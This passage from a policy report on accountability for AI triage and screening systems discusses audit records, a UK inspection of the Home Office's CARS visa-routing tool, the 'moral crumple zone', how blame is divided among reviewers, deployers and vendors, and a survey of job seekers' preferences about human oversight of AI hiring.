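An outsider can check such an explanation only if the organisation recorded what happened at the time. Many systems keep only the final decision and the name of the person who made it, which is not enough to reconstruct a case.

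| What the record holds | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The label, and the score behind it | How close the case was to a different label |
| The version of the model | Which software produced the label, and whether later tests apply to it |
| The threshold at that moment | Whether the same score would have led elsewhere on another day |
| The place in the queue | How many people the label put ahead |
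| The times when software labelled the case and a person first opened it | Whether the review came soon enough to help |
| What the reviewer had on screen, and which documents they opened | Whether they could have noticed the mistake |
| The reviewer's reasons, whether they agreed or disagreed | Whether they judged the case or only accepted the label |

It matters which version of the software was in use. EFF's records show that Innovaccer, the WISeR company in Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Anyone who later counts those approvals as the AI's judgements will misunderstand how it performs.

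Times need the same care, because one average can hide where a delay arose. Representative DelBene's office (2026) published a letter asking CMS how long WISeR companies took to reach a decision and, separately, how long doctors then waited for its tracking number. If the number is delayed, a patient could wait weeks even though the company decided within three days.

A record of what the reviewer saw shows what information had been lost before they signed. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) argues that a decision can go wrong even when everyone involved did competent work, because doubts and assumptions disappear as information passes from one stage to the next. The paper is theoretical and concerns executives, but a triage label is an extreme case of the same process. For example, when a score of 69 with no blood pressure reading becomes "routine",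 the reviewer sees only that label.

Organisations most often leave a caseworker's reasons for accepting a recommendation out of the file, as the Home Office does with IPIC. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, the file doesn't show whether the caseworker thought about it for ten minutes or accepted it at once. Asking for reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations helps only if staff write something specific to the case.

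Detailed records hold sensitive information, and staff may reasonably dislike a system that logs how long they spend on each file. An organisation can limit who sees the logs and use them to study the process, not to rank employees. It should also keep records for cases that nobody opened, since those have no reviewer who could explain them later.

### An inspector looks at a visa tool

An independent inspection of the Home Office shows how much an outsider can learn from ordinary records. The ministry sorts visit visa applications with the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which follows written rules. It checks each application against risk profiles, most of them tied to nationality, and against facts such as earlier travel, then labels it "complex" or "non-complex". Non-complex applications go to junior staff with a target of 40 to 50 a day, while complex ones go to more senior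 staff with a target of 25. The label therefore determines who reviews an application and how closely.

*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports what inspectors found when they visited two offices, interviewed staff and read 100 randomly chosen applications from a single day. Neal was then the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration.

The inspectors could check whether the tool followed its rules. Of the 100 applications, it had routed 96 correctly and one wrongly. In the other three, the tool was right but staff should later have moved the case. This shows that the labels matched the criteria, but not that the criteria identified the applications that needed more care.

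They could also measure delay. Staff finished 92% of that day's non-complex applications within the standard 15 working days but only 50% of the complex ones. The Home Office had predicted a "minimal" effect on service in its equality assessments. Complex cases naturally take longer, but both groups had paid the same fee.

Interviews revealed rules that an applicant could not have known about. The tool automatically treated one age group as non-complex, although the published policy did not mention age. At one office, staff ignored the non-complex label on applications from certain visa centres and sent them to senior colleagues. An investigator with only the policy and the software would have missed this practice.

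The inspectors had much more trouble establishing whether the label influenced decisions. In 81 of the 100 files, they saw no evidence that it had. But a decision-maker who trusted the label would probably not record that, so the lack of evidence in a file is only weak evidence that the label had no influence. Staff told the inspectors that they judged each case on its merits. This may be true, but it is also what they were trained to do.

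In the other 19 files, the decision-maker had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff explained that this was a standard line they were expected to include. The inspectors thought it conflicted with the guidance on avoiding bias. The Home Office replied that the audit trail needed the line to show that someone of the right grade had handled the case. Whichever side is right about its purpose, the line can't show how staff reached a decision, because they included it as standard.

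Comparing refusal rates would not have settled the matter either, since complex applications may deserve more refusals. The inspectors would have needed an experiment, such as giving the same 200 old applications to two groups of equally senior staff and showing the label to only one group. An inspectorate could run that test without knowing anything about the software, if the ministry allowed it.

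The inspection did not examine the applicants' side, so it can't show whether they understood why they were waiting. It also describes the tool as it was in the winter of 2022–23.

### The moral crumple zone

When a classification causes harm, the blame often falls on whoever's name is on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 account, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

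One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control room's designers had chosen what the light would show.

A nurse who accepts a wrong level 4 on a bad night can end up in the same position, and so can a caseworker who has only seconds to review each recommendation. The idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating and still accepts level 4 had the evidence and the power to act on it. One way to tell these cases apart is to give several other competent nurses the same file, on the same screen and with the same time limit. If most of them also accept the label, disciplining the first nurse will not prevent the next mistake.

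In the invented caseload of 10,000, reviewers may account for only a small share of the harm. The software misses 50 urgent cases, and the shortage of staff leaves another 70 unopened. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the 380 urgent cases they do read, they miss 38 more. That brings the organisation's total to 158 missed urgent cases, and the 38 that reviewers dismissed, about 24%, are the only ones with a reviewer's name on them.

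Holding reviewers responsible gives them a reason to take care with the cases they open, but does nothing for the 120 they don't open. It can also lead reviewers who fear blame to escalate everything, or to follow the label because departing from it is harder to defend. The second reaction fits Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results, which is that an official recommendation shields judges from blame.

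**The owner of the threshold** is a named person who sets it, can explain why it is 5% and not 20%, and can change it for every future case. But if that person can't hire staff, they may have to choose between a threshold that misses people and one that creates a queue too long to clear. They should answer for that choice and for reporting the staff shortage, while whoever controls the budget should answer for the shortage.

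The organisation that deploys the software, such as a hospital, employer or ministry, decides whether to buy it, how many reviewers to employ and what effect each label may have. It can also pay compensation. But blaming an organisation may leave nobody inside it feeling responsible. Canada's directive deals with this by making a particular senior official responsible.

Only the vendor can retrain the model, and it may see the same error at dozens of customers before any of them notices a pattern. But it usually can't see how busy a particular hospital is or whether nurses read the warnings. A vendor that carried all the liability might also protect itself by setting a very low threshold for warnings, leaving its customers to deal with the false alarms.

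WISeR splits responsibility between an agency, CMS, and its contractors. Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS still writes the rules, chooses the treatments and designs the payments. An agency can hold vendors to account, as CMS did in letters setting deadlines and threatening to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But when a patient gets a refusal overturned, the company's returned fee doesn't make up for the weeks the patient spent in pain.

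It would probably work best if the organisation using the system answered to the affected person in every case, then settled with its vendor and staff according to what each controlled. An applicant or patient can't be expected to find out whether a bad threshold, an unfinished model or a tired reviewer caused the harm, but the organisation can if it kept records. Being answerable would also give it a reason to keep them, as long as courts hold missing records against it. Otherwise, poor records might make it easier to deny that anything went wrong.

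### What job seekers would choose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested which protections matter to the people such systems judge. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers online, showed each of them eight pairs of invented hiring systems, and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers randomly varied six features, including how often a system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, to estimate how much each feature by itself raised the chance that people would choose a system.

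| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of 10% instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human re-examines a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can opt for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
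| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers thus valued a human decision-maker about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued an appeal more than twice as much as an audit, which is understandable because applicants can use an appeal themselves, while an audit mostly helps other people later. But an audit can also find people who don't know they have something to appeal, so this preference doesn't mean that audits do less good.

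People valued an appeal about the same whether the system's error rate was 10% or 30%, and the same was true of the opt-out and the audit. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value being treated with respect, whatever the outcome. They also acknowledge other explanations, such as that people expect an appeal to work less well at a company whose system makes many errors.

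The choices were hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing to get the protections. A real appeal takes time and may fail, and a real applicant often has no other employer to choose. The participants were also not a representative sample of job seekers.

The most revealing result for triage is that job seekers had only a slight preference, of 3 points, for AI that only makes suggestions over AI that screens applications first. A person can look at every application under the first arrangement but never sees the ones the software rejects under the second. Even so, the preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. An employer could therefore win most of the approval that comes with a human decision-maker while leaving every rejection at the screening stage to the software.
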